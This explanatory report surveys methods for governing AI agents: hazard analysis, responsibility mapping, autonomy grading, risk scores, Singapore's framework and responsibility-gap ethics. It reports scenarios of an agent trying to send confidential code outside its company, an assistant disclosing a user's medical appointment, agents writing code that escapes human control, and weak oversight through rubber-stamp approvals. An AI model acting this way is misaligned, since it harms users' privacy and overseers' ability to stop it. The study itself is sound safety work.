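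Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, included more of the organisation in the analysis. He considered an AI company whose staff use an agent to write code and run experiments, and focused on the theft of the company's intellectual property. One unsafe control action is shutting the agent down too late after it tries to send confidential code outside the company. In his scenario, the safety team detects the attempt but keeps the agent running under closer monitoring because managers want an important project finished. The team wrongly believes monitoring will be enough, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers.

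Testing the shutdown mechanism would not reveal this problem, because the mechanism works. The staff have the information and the means to stop the agent, but lack one of the other requirements for control. Mylius also describes a simpler technical scenario, in which a program issues a command to wipe the agent's memory between tasks, but a bug leaves some of the memory intact and nothing checks whether the wipe succeeded.

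According to Mylius, Elif Ayvali applied STPA in 2025 to the wider process of developing AI. This extends the analysis to decisions people make before a system goes into use, which the framework from Barrett and colleagues leaves out.

### Two applications to AI agents from 2026

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a coding agent used inside a generic company that builds the most advanced AI models. It reconstructs the company from public documents and combines STPA with two related methods.

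Carlucci and colleagues checked whether AI developers' published safety frameworks and the relevant regulations together describe complete control loops. They found no named person or team for four control actions: maintaining access policies, assessing catastrophic risks, pausing or restricting the system, and reporting incidents. The documents named someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could cut it back. Carlucci and colleagues do not conclude that companies lack such people, since public documents may not mention them, but an outsider cannot tell who would have to act. MIL-STD-882E is stricter on this point because it requires an identifiable official to accept a risk.

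The STPA stage identified a scenario in which the stop command arrives after the agent has done damage, either because the organisation takes too long to authorise the command or because the warning waits in a queue before anyone sees it. The calculation is the same as at the waterworks, but a coding agent may leave much less time to intervene.

Carlucci and colleagues used the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to look for harm that builds up through ordinary variations in people's work. For example, staff grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions and remove alerts that have never caught anything, while the amount of code grows and the number of reviewers stays the same. Each change may be reasonable, but they all reduce the safety margin, and for the same reasons. The company might also install a more capable model overnight while its monitoring remains tuned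 to the old one. Human review may also protect less than expected, because reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and may simply confirm that explanation.

Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts working from the same documents would probably draw a different control structure and list different hazards. They lacked the operational data to confirm that any of the problems occur in practice, so they declined to rank the hazards by severity or likelihood. Someone inside the company would still have to estimate which hazards matter most, though a map like theirs provides a better list to start from.

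Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, turned the results of an STPA-style analysis into rules that software can enforce. Their example is an office assistant that can read a calendar, change events and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues. The assistant is permitted both to read the calendar and to send the email, and the harm comes from combining them.

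Developers first list the people the agent affects and what each of them values. The user values privacy, so disclosing private information counts as a loss. Colleagues want to know promptly when a meeting moves, so a late notice is another loss. The developers turn these losses into requirements, and then into rules about where data may go and which actions must follow others. Software outside the agent checks each action against the rules before it happens. It blocks private data from going to people who should not see it, requires a notice after each change, allows routine messages, and asks the user about uncertain cases.

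The user therefore has fewer requests to approve, which matters because people stop paying attention to constant prompts. But the rules depend on labels, so if the appointment has the wrong privacy label, the software may let the email through. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built software to enforce the rules on a working agent. They tested the idea only in a formal model, where a program searched action sequences up to a limited length and found leaks only when the rules were absent.

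AI also helps with the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues used large language models to suggest causal scenarios, and warned that this can skew which ones analysts consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to this kind of tool. The hazards it identifies include reports that go out by email before anyone has resolved the validation errors, and findings that carry the wrong model version.

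### From control to duties

An STPA map shows who can act, but not necessarily who has a duty to. Ryan and colleagues developed a notation for these duties, based on the statement that an *actor* is responsible for an *occurrence*.

An actor is a person, an institution or an AI system. An occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission, such as testing an update or failing to answer an alarm. The map also shows *resources*, which actors produce or use, such as training data, warnings and predictions. Lines between these elements can show that an actor is responsible for an occurrence, uses a resource, answers to another actor or acts in another's place. Each responsibility line is labelled as role, causal, legal or moral.

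A team of specialists draws the map and then examines each occurrence using a set of guidewords, a technique borrowed from the chemical industry. The examples below apply the guidewords to the waterworks.

| Guideword | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody has the task of telling the integrator about the rinse schedule |
| Misassigned | The duty operator must approve software updates, which she has no training to assess |
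| Overloaded | She answers calls about burst pipes while watching the chlorine |
| Duplicated or conflicting | The operator and a manager both change the alarm levels, each undoing the other's work |
| Insufficient | The integrator tests the update, but only with uninterrupted sensor data |
| Early, late or out of order | The utility trains its operators a week after the update goes live |
| Incorrect | A technician records the wrong time for the rinse |

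This map doesn't match the control structure in two places. The operator has a duty to prevent overdoses but lacks the information she needs to do so. The integrator could have prevented this overdose by asking about the sensor, but nobody had given it that duty. Moving a duty to someone who can fulfil it, or giving its current holder more control, would address either problem.

Ryan and colleagues used the notation to examine the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. They also used it to look for problems before any accident had happened, in an AI tool they were developing for doctors who treat people with type 2 diabetes. The tool estimates whether a patient has a high or low risk of a related condition or a serious event, such as a heart attack, within six months. During a consultation, the doctor sees the prediction and the patient data that influenced it most, and can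 disregard the prediction.

The map also includes people and organisations outside the consulting room. Staff at many clinics entered the patient records that the developers used for training, and other companies or volunteers wrote the software tools. Regulators approve medical devices and publish clinical guidelines. Ryan and colleagues gave good practice in developing medical AI a place on the map, but could not name an actor responsible for it because no established guidance existed. They also found that someone needed to be made responsible for checking the software tools, since a bug in them could affect the predictions without being noticed.

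Their published extract lists seven problems. Two of the remedies are checks on the software tools and the training data. The rest rely mostly on the doctor, who has to talk to the patient, consult the tool's explanation, follow the patient's progress and put clinical expertise first. These tasks could lengthen consultations and overload the doctor. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the tool may increase the doctor's burden of risk instead of reducing it. They worry that the doctor could become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for outputs that other people's work produced.

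Several of these remedies also look weak because they depend on the tool's explanation to help the doctor catch a bad prediction. The same extract lists as a problem that the explanation may offer little insight, since a piece of patient data can have a similar influence whether the tool predicts a high risk or a low one. Because the map shows each safeguard as a task or resource with possible faults of its own, it exposes a circularity that the statement "the clinician makes the final decision" would hide.

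### Whether the maps find hazards that other methods miss

The most concrete evidence for STPA comes from a pilot study at Google. Mylius reports that two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects in the company's services. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but this is the company's own estimate, and the study concerns the reliability of online services. The study also doesn't show whether the same engineers would have found the defects with another method.

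Barrett and colleagues cite Leveson for the claim that STPA has identified hazards in conventional systems that other common, less structured methods missed. This evidence is relevant, but Leveson created the technique, and systems without AI may be easier to map. The comparisons for AI are less direct. Mylius found causes of harm that an earlier safety argument for the same scenario had not spelled out. That argument was a sketch, not meant to be exhaustive, so one would expect a longer analysis to add something. He accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

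Carlucci and colleagues argue that tests of an AI model alone would not have revealed their findings, and this seems right. A test of coding ability cannot show that nobody has the authority to pause a deployment. This supports examining the organisation, but it does not show that STPA is the best way to do so. They ruled out fault trees and several other established methods because of how those methods work, without trying them on the same company.

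A fairer test would give separate teams the same system and the same amount of time, but a different method each. Independent engineers could then judge which hazards were real, and the company could compare the lists with later incidents. The test should also count false leads, because a very long list is almost certain to include some real hazards. Twenty commands with four types of unsafe control action already give analysts 80 questions.

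The responsibility maps have even less evidence to support them. Ryan and colleagues cite expert and peer review, and the missing tasks they found in their own project. They say they still need to show that the method identifies real problems and helps to fix them. One possible test is to check, after an accident, whether the diabetes map had included the cause, though they note that it would be unethical to cause an accident for this purpose.

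## Grading AI agents by how much the user can control

Specialists can spend months mapping the controls and duties around one system. A company that runs dozens of AI agents may want something quicker, such as a grade showing how much control a person keeps over each agent. Researchers have proposed several grading schemes since 2025, and some use the grade in a formula for risk.

### Where the levels come from

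In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces graded levels of automation to this scale. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues later refined the scale into a model of both types and levels of automation. The SAE levels then showed that regulators and an industry could organise their work around such a scale.

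There are now many scales, and the same number can mean different things on each. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) compare five of them in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*. Level 4 on the driving scale means the car handles its own emergencies. On a scale for human oversight, it means an AI system acts first and informs a person afterwards. On a scale based on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it means the system can complete a task that would take a person about a day. This last scale measures capability, so a high level doesn't show that anyone has given up control.

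### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang base their levels on what the user does while the agent works.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Control the agent must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves the action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can edit what the agent produces | Either side can hand over control, and both can see the progress |
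| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, and can ask for changes | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| 4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs | An emergency off switch |

"Operator" here means a user who does most of the work with the agent's help. The duty operator at the waterworks could have any of the five roles.

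Feng and colleagues describe five versions of one agent, all with the same model, tools and computer, to show that autonomy is a design choice. In each version, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. The Level 1 agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At Level 2, the user might analyse the data while the agent summarises reports. The Level 3 agent plans the research and asks the user which topics deserve more attention. The Level 4 agent asks only for things like a password or approval of the report's format, and the Level 5 agent delivers a finished report without asking anything.

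The most important loss of control comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the user is a collaborator who can take over the agent's work at any point, while at Level 3, the user is a consultant who may only be able to pause the agent and request changes. If the dosing agent were at Level 3, an operator who noticed an overdose could stop the agent but might be unable to set the correct dose without a separate manual control for the pump. The levels describe only the control the agent's own design provides.

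A low level also does not guarantee that a person is in control, because Feng and colleagues count another AI system as a user if it issues the request. A dosing agent that waits for a supervising agent to approve each dose could be at Level 1 even if no one at the plant is monitoring either agent.

The design-choice argument is convincing about what developers can build, but developers can't fully determine how people will use an agent. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that users may stop paying attention and approve actions without thinking. A Level 4 agent with such a user behaves much like a Level 5 agent. Users may also misunderstand when they need to take over from an agent, as some participants did in a study cited in *Defining AI Agents*.

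Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think it might be justified if the agent runs in a closed simulation, or if developers can show that human intervention makes the results worse.

### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue *autonomy certificates* stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The certifier would then run its own tests. A certificate would apply only to one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them. At the waterworks, the update that made the agent respond to five minutes of readings might therefore have triggered a review. But the reviewers would have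 been checking the agent's autonomy, so they might still have missed the sensor's rinse.

The certificates could also correct misleading results from pass-or-fail safety tests. Suppose a test checks whether an agent can earn money entirely by itself. A Level 5 agent succeeds, while a Level 4 agent fails because it stops to ask for approval. If one click lets the Level 4 agent continue, the two agents pose similar risks, even though the test makes the Level 4 agent look much safer.

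Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level with an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches the required success rate, it is at Level 5. If not, the testers add approvals, then advice, and so on, until it succeeds, and the least help it needed determines its level.

This procedure partly blurs the distinction between autonomy and capability. The test detects whether an agent has to wait for approval, but it can also give a low level to an agent that simply makes many mistakes. For example, a dosing agent that never has to wait for anyone would get a low level if it reached the required success rate only when an operator kept correcting its doses, although nothing in its design restrains it. Putting a better model in the same product would raise its level without changing anyone's control. A certifier would need to test separately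 whether the agent can act without permission and whether it succeeds when it does.

### Reading autonomy from an agent's code

Cihon and colleagues assess an agent by inspecting the code that connects the AI model to its tools and users, without running the agent. This costs less than testing and can't cause an accident. They rate two attributes that affect the agent's impact and three that affect oversight.

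| Attribute | Least autonomous | Most autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Full access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration (how agents interact) | A fixed sequence | No set end |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

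Many of these ratings depend on a few settings. For example, AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for building agents, has a setting for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". An inspector can quickly find such settings in many programs.

In a pilot, three researchers rated ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight received the highest autonomy rating for actions because they could run arbitrary code, and seven received the highest rating for never consulting the user. All ten logged or displayed their activity. Developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, which suggests that whoever chooses the defaults has considerable influence over how much control users have. One application, Composio, repeatedly overrode the default that runs code inside a protected container.

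The researchers' independent ratings agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was highest for orchestration (0.67) and human involvement (0.65), and lowest for actions (0.30). The low figure for actions is a serious weakness, because a risk assessor needs to know what an agent can do. Developers often add their own tools, and it can be hard to tell from the code what those tools allow. The sample was a small set of popular or otherwise notable open-source projects, so the results may not apply to commercial agents.

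Even a correct reading of an agent's settings can give a wrong idea of how much the user controls. An AutoGen agent set to "always" requests human input after every step, but it may continue after a delay if the developer has also set an automatic reply. A human may oversee one agent while several others work under it without consulting anyone. Reading the code doesn't reveal whether the user understands what she is approving, or how the agent will behave in an unfamiliar situation. An inspector at the waterworks could confirm that the approval button exists, but would have to watch a shift to find out whether the operator checks the dose before pressing it.

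### Turning grades into risk scores

ARC uses Feng and colleagues' levels as one input to a risk tier. An organisation also scores its agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, including how far its actions can be reversed, how many people it could harm and how sensitive its data are. The rules amount to this:

- Tier 3, high risk: any score is 3, or the agent is at autonomy Level 5.
- Tier 2, medium risk: the highest score is 2.
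- Tier 1, low risk: every score is 1.

Liu and colleagues also average the scores and place an agent in at least Tier 2 if the average is 1.5 or more. This never changes the result, because the average can't reach 1.5 unless some score is 2 or 3, and a score that high already decides the tier. They also say that Levels 3 and 4 can move a "borderline" agent from Tier 1 to Tier 2, but they don't define "borderline".

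They argue that one high score should decide the tier because no number of safe features should cancel out a dangerous one. The decision-support system in their example averages only 1.42 but is in Tier 3 because it handles regulated data. But the tiers then stop distinguishing between dangerous systems. An agent used to dose a town's water would probably score 3 for the number of people it could harm, whether it sets the dose or only recommends one, so the utility could not lower the agent's tier by choosing the safer design.

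A different formula comes from Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, who designed it for financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

Here I is the potential impact, from 1 to 10, and A is the degree of autonomy, from 1 to 5. T is a score for the agent's tools:

T = min(0.5n₁ + n₂ + 2.5n₃ + 5n₄, 20)

The four counts are for tools that read internal data (n₁), read external data (n₂), make reversible changes (n₃) and make irreversible changes (n₄). The cap of 20 prevents an agent from scoring high just because it has many harmless tools. For example, an agent with 60 read-only tools still ends up in the lowest-risk tier. The maximum score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or above are in Tier 1, those from 15.2 up to 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. Tier 1 is the riskiest, the reverse of ARC.

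Suppose the dosing agent has an impact of 10 because an overdose could kill someone. It reads two internal sensors and controls one pump, whose effects are irreversible once people drink the water. Its tool score is 2 × 0.5 + 5 = 6, which adds 2.4 to the total, and the rest of the total depends on the oversight.

| A | Oversight of the dosing agent | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nobody reviews individual doses | 32.4 | 1 |
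| 4 | The agent refers only exceptions to the operator | 26.4 | 2 |
| 3 | The operator reads a summary of the log every day | 20.4 | 2 |
| 2 | The operator can veto a dose before a time limit expires | 14.4 | 3 |
| 1 | The operator approves every dose | 8.4 | 3 |

Reading the log once a day reduces the score by 12 points, but if overdosed water leaves the plant in 30 minutes, the operator will usually read about the overdose after people have drunk the water. The chance to veto puts the agent in Tier 3, the lowest tier, even if the operator is asleep when the time limit expires. Tier 1 agents must pass attack tests and tests of extreme inputs before use, while Tier 3 agents need only a check on the distribution of their outputs. A potentially lethal agent could therefore avoid the strictest tests because of a safeguard nobody has shown to work.

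The formula may also count oversight twice. Narayanan and Nagaraj give an impact of 10 to an agent that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation, and 5 to one that makes recommendations to a human decision-maker. An assessor who followed these examples could lower both I and A because of the same approval step.

A second score covers agents that depend on each other. It adds 15 points for each upstream agent that has failed and 5 for each one that the system has blocked as a result. For example, a program that formats reports scores 4.8 by itself, but 29.8 when one agent it depends on fails and two others are blocked. The second score measures only how deeply a failure has spread. If any upstream agent fails, the system blocks every agent downstream of it, whatever its score.

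### Whether the numbers track harm

Neither scoring scheme is calibrated against records of actual harm. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested theirs on 17 invented agents with computer-generated data. They call the score "calibrated", but they chose the tool cap for the simulation and say that real users would need to calibrate it against operational data. The simulation shows that the software follows its rules, but it can't show that an agent with a score of 30 causes more harm than one with a score of 15.

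Liu and colleagues describe their example scores as illustrative. They compiled a checklist of risks for coding assistants from disclosed attacks, which is a reasonable way to decide what to look for, but the checklist doesn't measure how often agents in each tier cause harm. One of their examples also shows how much an agent's tier depends on the scorer. They describe transaction agents as able to execute purchases and payments. Under the rubric, full authority to execute transactions scores 3, which would put such an agent in Tier 3. But they give it 1, the score for read-only or advisory systems, which puts it in Tier 2.

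To calibrate a score, researchers would need to grade many agents before use and record the incidents, near misses and hours of operation for each. They could then check whether the higher tiers had more or worse incidents per hour. Until someone does this, an organisation can use the tiers to decide which agents to examine first, but a low tier is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

### Singapore's framework

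Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched official guidance on AI agents at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, a government agency, developed the guidance, titled *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version dates from May, with an update in June, and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

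Like Feng and colleagues, IMDA separates an agent's autonomy from what its tools and permissions allow it to do. In its guidance, autonomy affects how likely an error is, because an agent that plans its own work is less predictable, while the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions affect how bad the error would be. Other risk factors include the complexity of the task and whether an outside supplier runs the agent, since the organisation using it may then have less control and see less of what happens.

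IMDA advises organisations to limit risk before deployment by restricting the agent's tools, data and access to other systems. It also recommends having the system enforce human approval where possible, because an agent may "forget" an instruction to ask first, or an attacker may bypass it. According to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, each agent should have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent or a user. An investigator could then trace an action to someone who had a duty to oversee it, unless the chain ends at another agent.

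Organisations should define who is responsible for what, both among their own staff and between themselves and their suppliers. They should require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and audit whether this oversight still works, for example by tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves everything within two seconds is probably not reading the requests, though a low override rate could also mean that the agent makes few mistakes.

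IMDA's guidance includes an example from Dayos, which uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos rated each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user, without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
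| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing; people do the work |

This seems more useful than one grade for the whole agent, since the same agent has different permissions for different tasks. However, the example comes from the company and includes its savings on software licences ($121,000 a year) but not the number of errors the audits found. Some access requests may also be riskier than their place in the first row suggests. If the agent gives the wrong person access to payroll data, an engineer can withdraw the access, but that person will still know any salaries they have seen.

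### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade agents on five levels by how much of the program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At higher levels, it chooses between paths, selects tools and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code, and they argue that developers should not build agents of this kind.

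Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product descriptions and news reports to see how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. A more autonomous agent can do more for its user, but the risks to safety, security and privacy also increase, and errors can accumulate over many steps. At the first four levels, developers control the code available to the agent and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. At the top level, the agent writes its own code, so it might create security breaches that developers did not foresee, or override human control altogether. They find no clear benefit that would justify this risk, and prefer semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control.

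They support the argument with a nuclear false alarm from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example is a good argument for giving people independent information and time to check it, but a weaker one for approval by someone who sees only what the machine displays.

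The scope of the proposed ban is unclear. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top. On that scale, a coding assistant that asks permission before every run would count as fully autonomous, while Feng and colleagues could place it at Level 1. Most of the applications in the AutoGen pilot could run arbitrary code, so a ban based on the scale would cover many ordinary products. The narrower definition is easier to defend because an agent that writes new code can still be constrained. For example, if its code runs in a container that blocks internet access, the code can't remove the block unless the container has a flaw.

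Defenders of full autonomy argue that it could compensate for human error and irrationality. Some also expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous, and hope it would help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that humans should keep some control over such a system too. Listing these hoped-for benefits doesn't show why a system would need to be beyond human control to deliver them.

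A more practical objection is that people can't supervise everything. IMDA considers continuous oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, and warns that constant approval requests lead to fatigue and excessive trust in the machine. Suppose a company runs 50 agents and each requests one approval a minute. Reviewing an hour's requests at ten seconds each would take more than eight hours, so the company would need nine full-time reviewers to keep up.

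This is a strong argument against approving every action, but Mitchell and colleagues would let semi-autonomous agents carry out routine steps alone, within limits that people have set. That position is compatible with IMDA's advice to reserve approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions. Both approaches depend on identifying those actions correctly, and an agent's autonomy level doesn't show which ones they are.

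### Two agents at the same level

Suppose the utility has a north plant and a south plant, each with a Level 4 dosing agent. Each agent sets doses by itself and needs approval only to shut down its plant. At either plant, ten times the normal dose would be dangerous, and the operator needs 20 minutes from the start of an overdose to notice it and stop the pump.

| | North plant | South plant |
|---|---|---|
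| Permissions | Raise the dose by at most 10% of the normal dose per hour | Set any dose the pump can deliver, and open the outlet valve |
| Reversibility | Water waits in a tank that the utility can drain | Water goes straight into the mains |
| Speed | One change an hour | A change every few seconds |
| Time before dangerous water can reach the mains | At least 90 hours | 15 minutes |

The north agent would need 90 hours to raise the dose tenfold from normal, so several shifts of operators could catch the error. The south agent could do it with one command, and the operator would be five minutes too late. The operator has the same role, training and approval button at both plants, but she has control over this hazard only at the north plant.

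The risk scores barely reflect the difference. ARC would probably put both agents in Tier 3 because each serves the public. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, both have an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 4. If the north agent has two sensors and one reversible control, it scores 25.4. If the south agent has two sensors and two irreversible controls, it scores 28.4. Both are in Tier 2, though the south agent is just below the cut-off of 28.5. IMDA's approach would distinguish them better because it considers permissions and reversibility separately. IMDA also warns that agents can act too fast for people to intervene, but it doesn't list speed as a factor in rating an agent's risk.

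An agent at a higher level can also be much safer. If a third agent only reads the sensors and writes a nightly maintenance report without consulting anyone, it is at Level 5, and ARC automatically puts it in the same tier as the agent at the south plant.

Lowering the south agent to Level 1 wouldn't be practical, because the operator would have to approve a dose every few seconds. The utility could instead install a holding tank like the north plant's and a hardware limit on how fast the dose can rise. The south agent would still be at Level 4, but the operator would have days instead of minutes to correct an overdose.

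## Whether responsibility follows control: the moral arguments

If the agent at the south plant overdoses the water, the operator will be five minutes too late to stop it, even if she does everything right. It seems unfair to blame her, because blame requires that a person could have controlled the outcome and reasonably foreseen it. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition.

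The principle is easy to apply to ordinary machines. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explains that an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by telling her what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. Some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and it falls into a hole, society bears the cost.

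### Learning machines and the responsibility gap

Matthias argues that machines that learn no longer fit this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having alternatives to choose from.
2. Some machines change their own rules while they work, in response to what they encounter.
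3. Neither the makers nor the operators of these machines can predict or control their behaviour well enough to satisfy premise 1.
4. Therefore, these machines cause some harms for which it is not just to hold anyone responsible.

These cases form the *responsibility gap*. Matthias thinks society can't avoid this gap by giving up the machines, because simpler programs can't handle tasks such as controlling traffic or exploring other planets.

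He supports premise 3 by describing how programmers have gradually lost control. A programmer who writes every line can find and correct any error. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers have to infer its behaviour from tests. A machine that keeps learning by trial and error while in use can change after the tests, and it has to make some mistakes to improve. An agent that operates out of its maker's sight may also do damage long before the maker hears about it.

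One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise the average waiting time, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use. If a developer freezes a model after training, others can at least test the version they will run, though they still can't read its weights. The overdose during the sensor's rinse doesn't fit the argument well either, because it came from a setting the integrator had chosen, not one the agent had learned.

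### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. In his example, an AI-controlled aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It attacks for a reason of its own, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. It has not malfunctioned or misidentified the soldiers.

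1. A means of fighting is ethical only if it is normally possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if it learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence its choices but do not determine them.
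4. The weapon is not responsible, because punishment requires suffering and the weapon cannot suffer in the relevant sense.
5. Therefore, it is unethical to use such weapons.

Premise 1 includes the word "normally" because Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible. He defends the premise by appealing to respect for the enemy. An army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Another, practical reason is that courts can't prosecute war crimes if nobody can identify the people responsible.

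Having a human approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects armies to abandon this. Combat may become too fast for people, and the enemy can jam the link between a weapon and its supervisor. Approval may also solve less than it appears to, because a fighter pilot who makes the final decision may be relying on an AI system to tell friend from foe, much as the duty operator relies on her screen.

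One reply to premise 3 is that the officer accepted the risk by sending the weapon. Sparrow accepts this reply for existing weapons, which he compares to long-range artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails for more autonomous weapons, because their autonomy involves more than unpredictability. Armies expect these weapons to be more reliable than artillery, but they could choose a target that nobody intended.

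Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too autonomous for their commanders to control but too young to be responsible for what they do. The comparison may weaken his argument. Many people would at least partly blame a commander who sends children into battle for what they do there, because he gave weapons to people who could not be responsible for how they used them. Sparrow worries that it would be unfair to hold a commander entirely responsible for actions he did not control. That is a good reason to limit the blame, but it does not show that the commander deserves none.

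### Control over the decision to deploy

The utility can't stop an overdose at the south plant once it begins, but it decides whether the agent may set doses there. It may therefore be to blame for an overdose because it controlled that earlier decision.

This reply works only if the utility could have foreseen the harm when it made the decision. Suppose overdoses begin on one night in 1,000 and nothing stops them. Nobody can say which night will be the first, but if the nights are independent, the chance of at least one overdose in three years (1,095 nights) is:

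1 − 0.999¹⁰⁹⁵ ≈ 0.67

A limiter that made overdoses a hundred times rarer would reduce the chance to about 1%. If the managers know these figures and leave out the limiter to save money, they can foresee an overdose and could prevent most of the risk. Matthias rejects statistics as an answer to the question of responsibility, because a good average doesn't guarantee that a lift will make no errors. But people can be to blame for taking a risk without knowing exactly how it will turn out, as when a driver speeds past a school without knowing which child he might hit.

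Matthias partly anticipates this reply. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly describing their dangers, but adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. He also discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. If the alternative is no diagnosis, using the program may be the right decision, and a patient who suffers because of a false alarm may have nobody to blame.

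How much of the gap the reply closes depends on what people knew and did beforehand.

| Before the overdose | Who seems to be to blame |
|---|---|
| The utility knew the risk and refused to pay for a cheap limiter | The utility's managers |
| The integrator hid tests that showed frequent overdoses | The integrator |
| Several organisations made reasonable choices, but nobody checked how the choices fitted together | Possibly whoever should have assigned that task |
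| The utility installed a limiter and a holding tank, and both failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed | Nobody |

The last case remains a gap, but it can arise without autonomy. A conventional pump can also fail in a way nobody could have foreseen. Autonomous systems may make such cases more common, which is a reason to test these systems more thoroughly and limit what they can do.

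It is also unclear what the managers in the first case are to blame for. Suppose two utilities refuse to buy the same limiter. One has no overdose in three years, while the other poisons a town. Their managers made the same decision with the same information, so if blame depends only on what people control, they are equally to blame. But only the second utility made people ill, and those people want someone to answer for it.

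This problem is more serious for weapons. Relatives of the soldiers who surrendered want to know why the soldiers were killed, and an officer who says that the risk seemed acceptable explains only why the army used the weapon. The deployment reply is therefore more convincing for civilian accidents than for weapons that select human targets.

Da Silva (2024) observes in *Responsibility Gaps* that some people try to close the responsibility gap for weapons by holding commanders responsible, but that other uses of AI have nobody in a comparable role. The paper's example is a self-driving car that makes an error its developers could not reasonably have predicted. The waterworks is an easier case than the car, because the utility already has a duty to supply safe water.

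### What people can owe without being to blame

Someone may have to explain an overdose even if nobody deserves blame for it. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap identified in earlier work.

| Gap | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone to blame for the system's action |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the system's recommendation to the other individuals involved |
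| Public accountability | An official or other role holder who can explain it to the people affected |
| Active responsibility | Developers or users who know their duties and are able and motivated to fulfil them |

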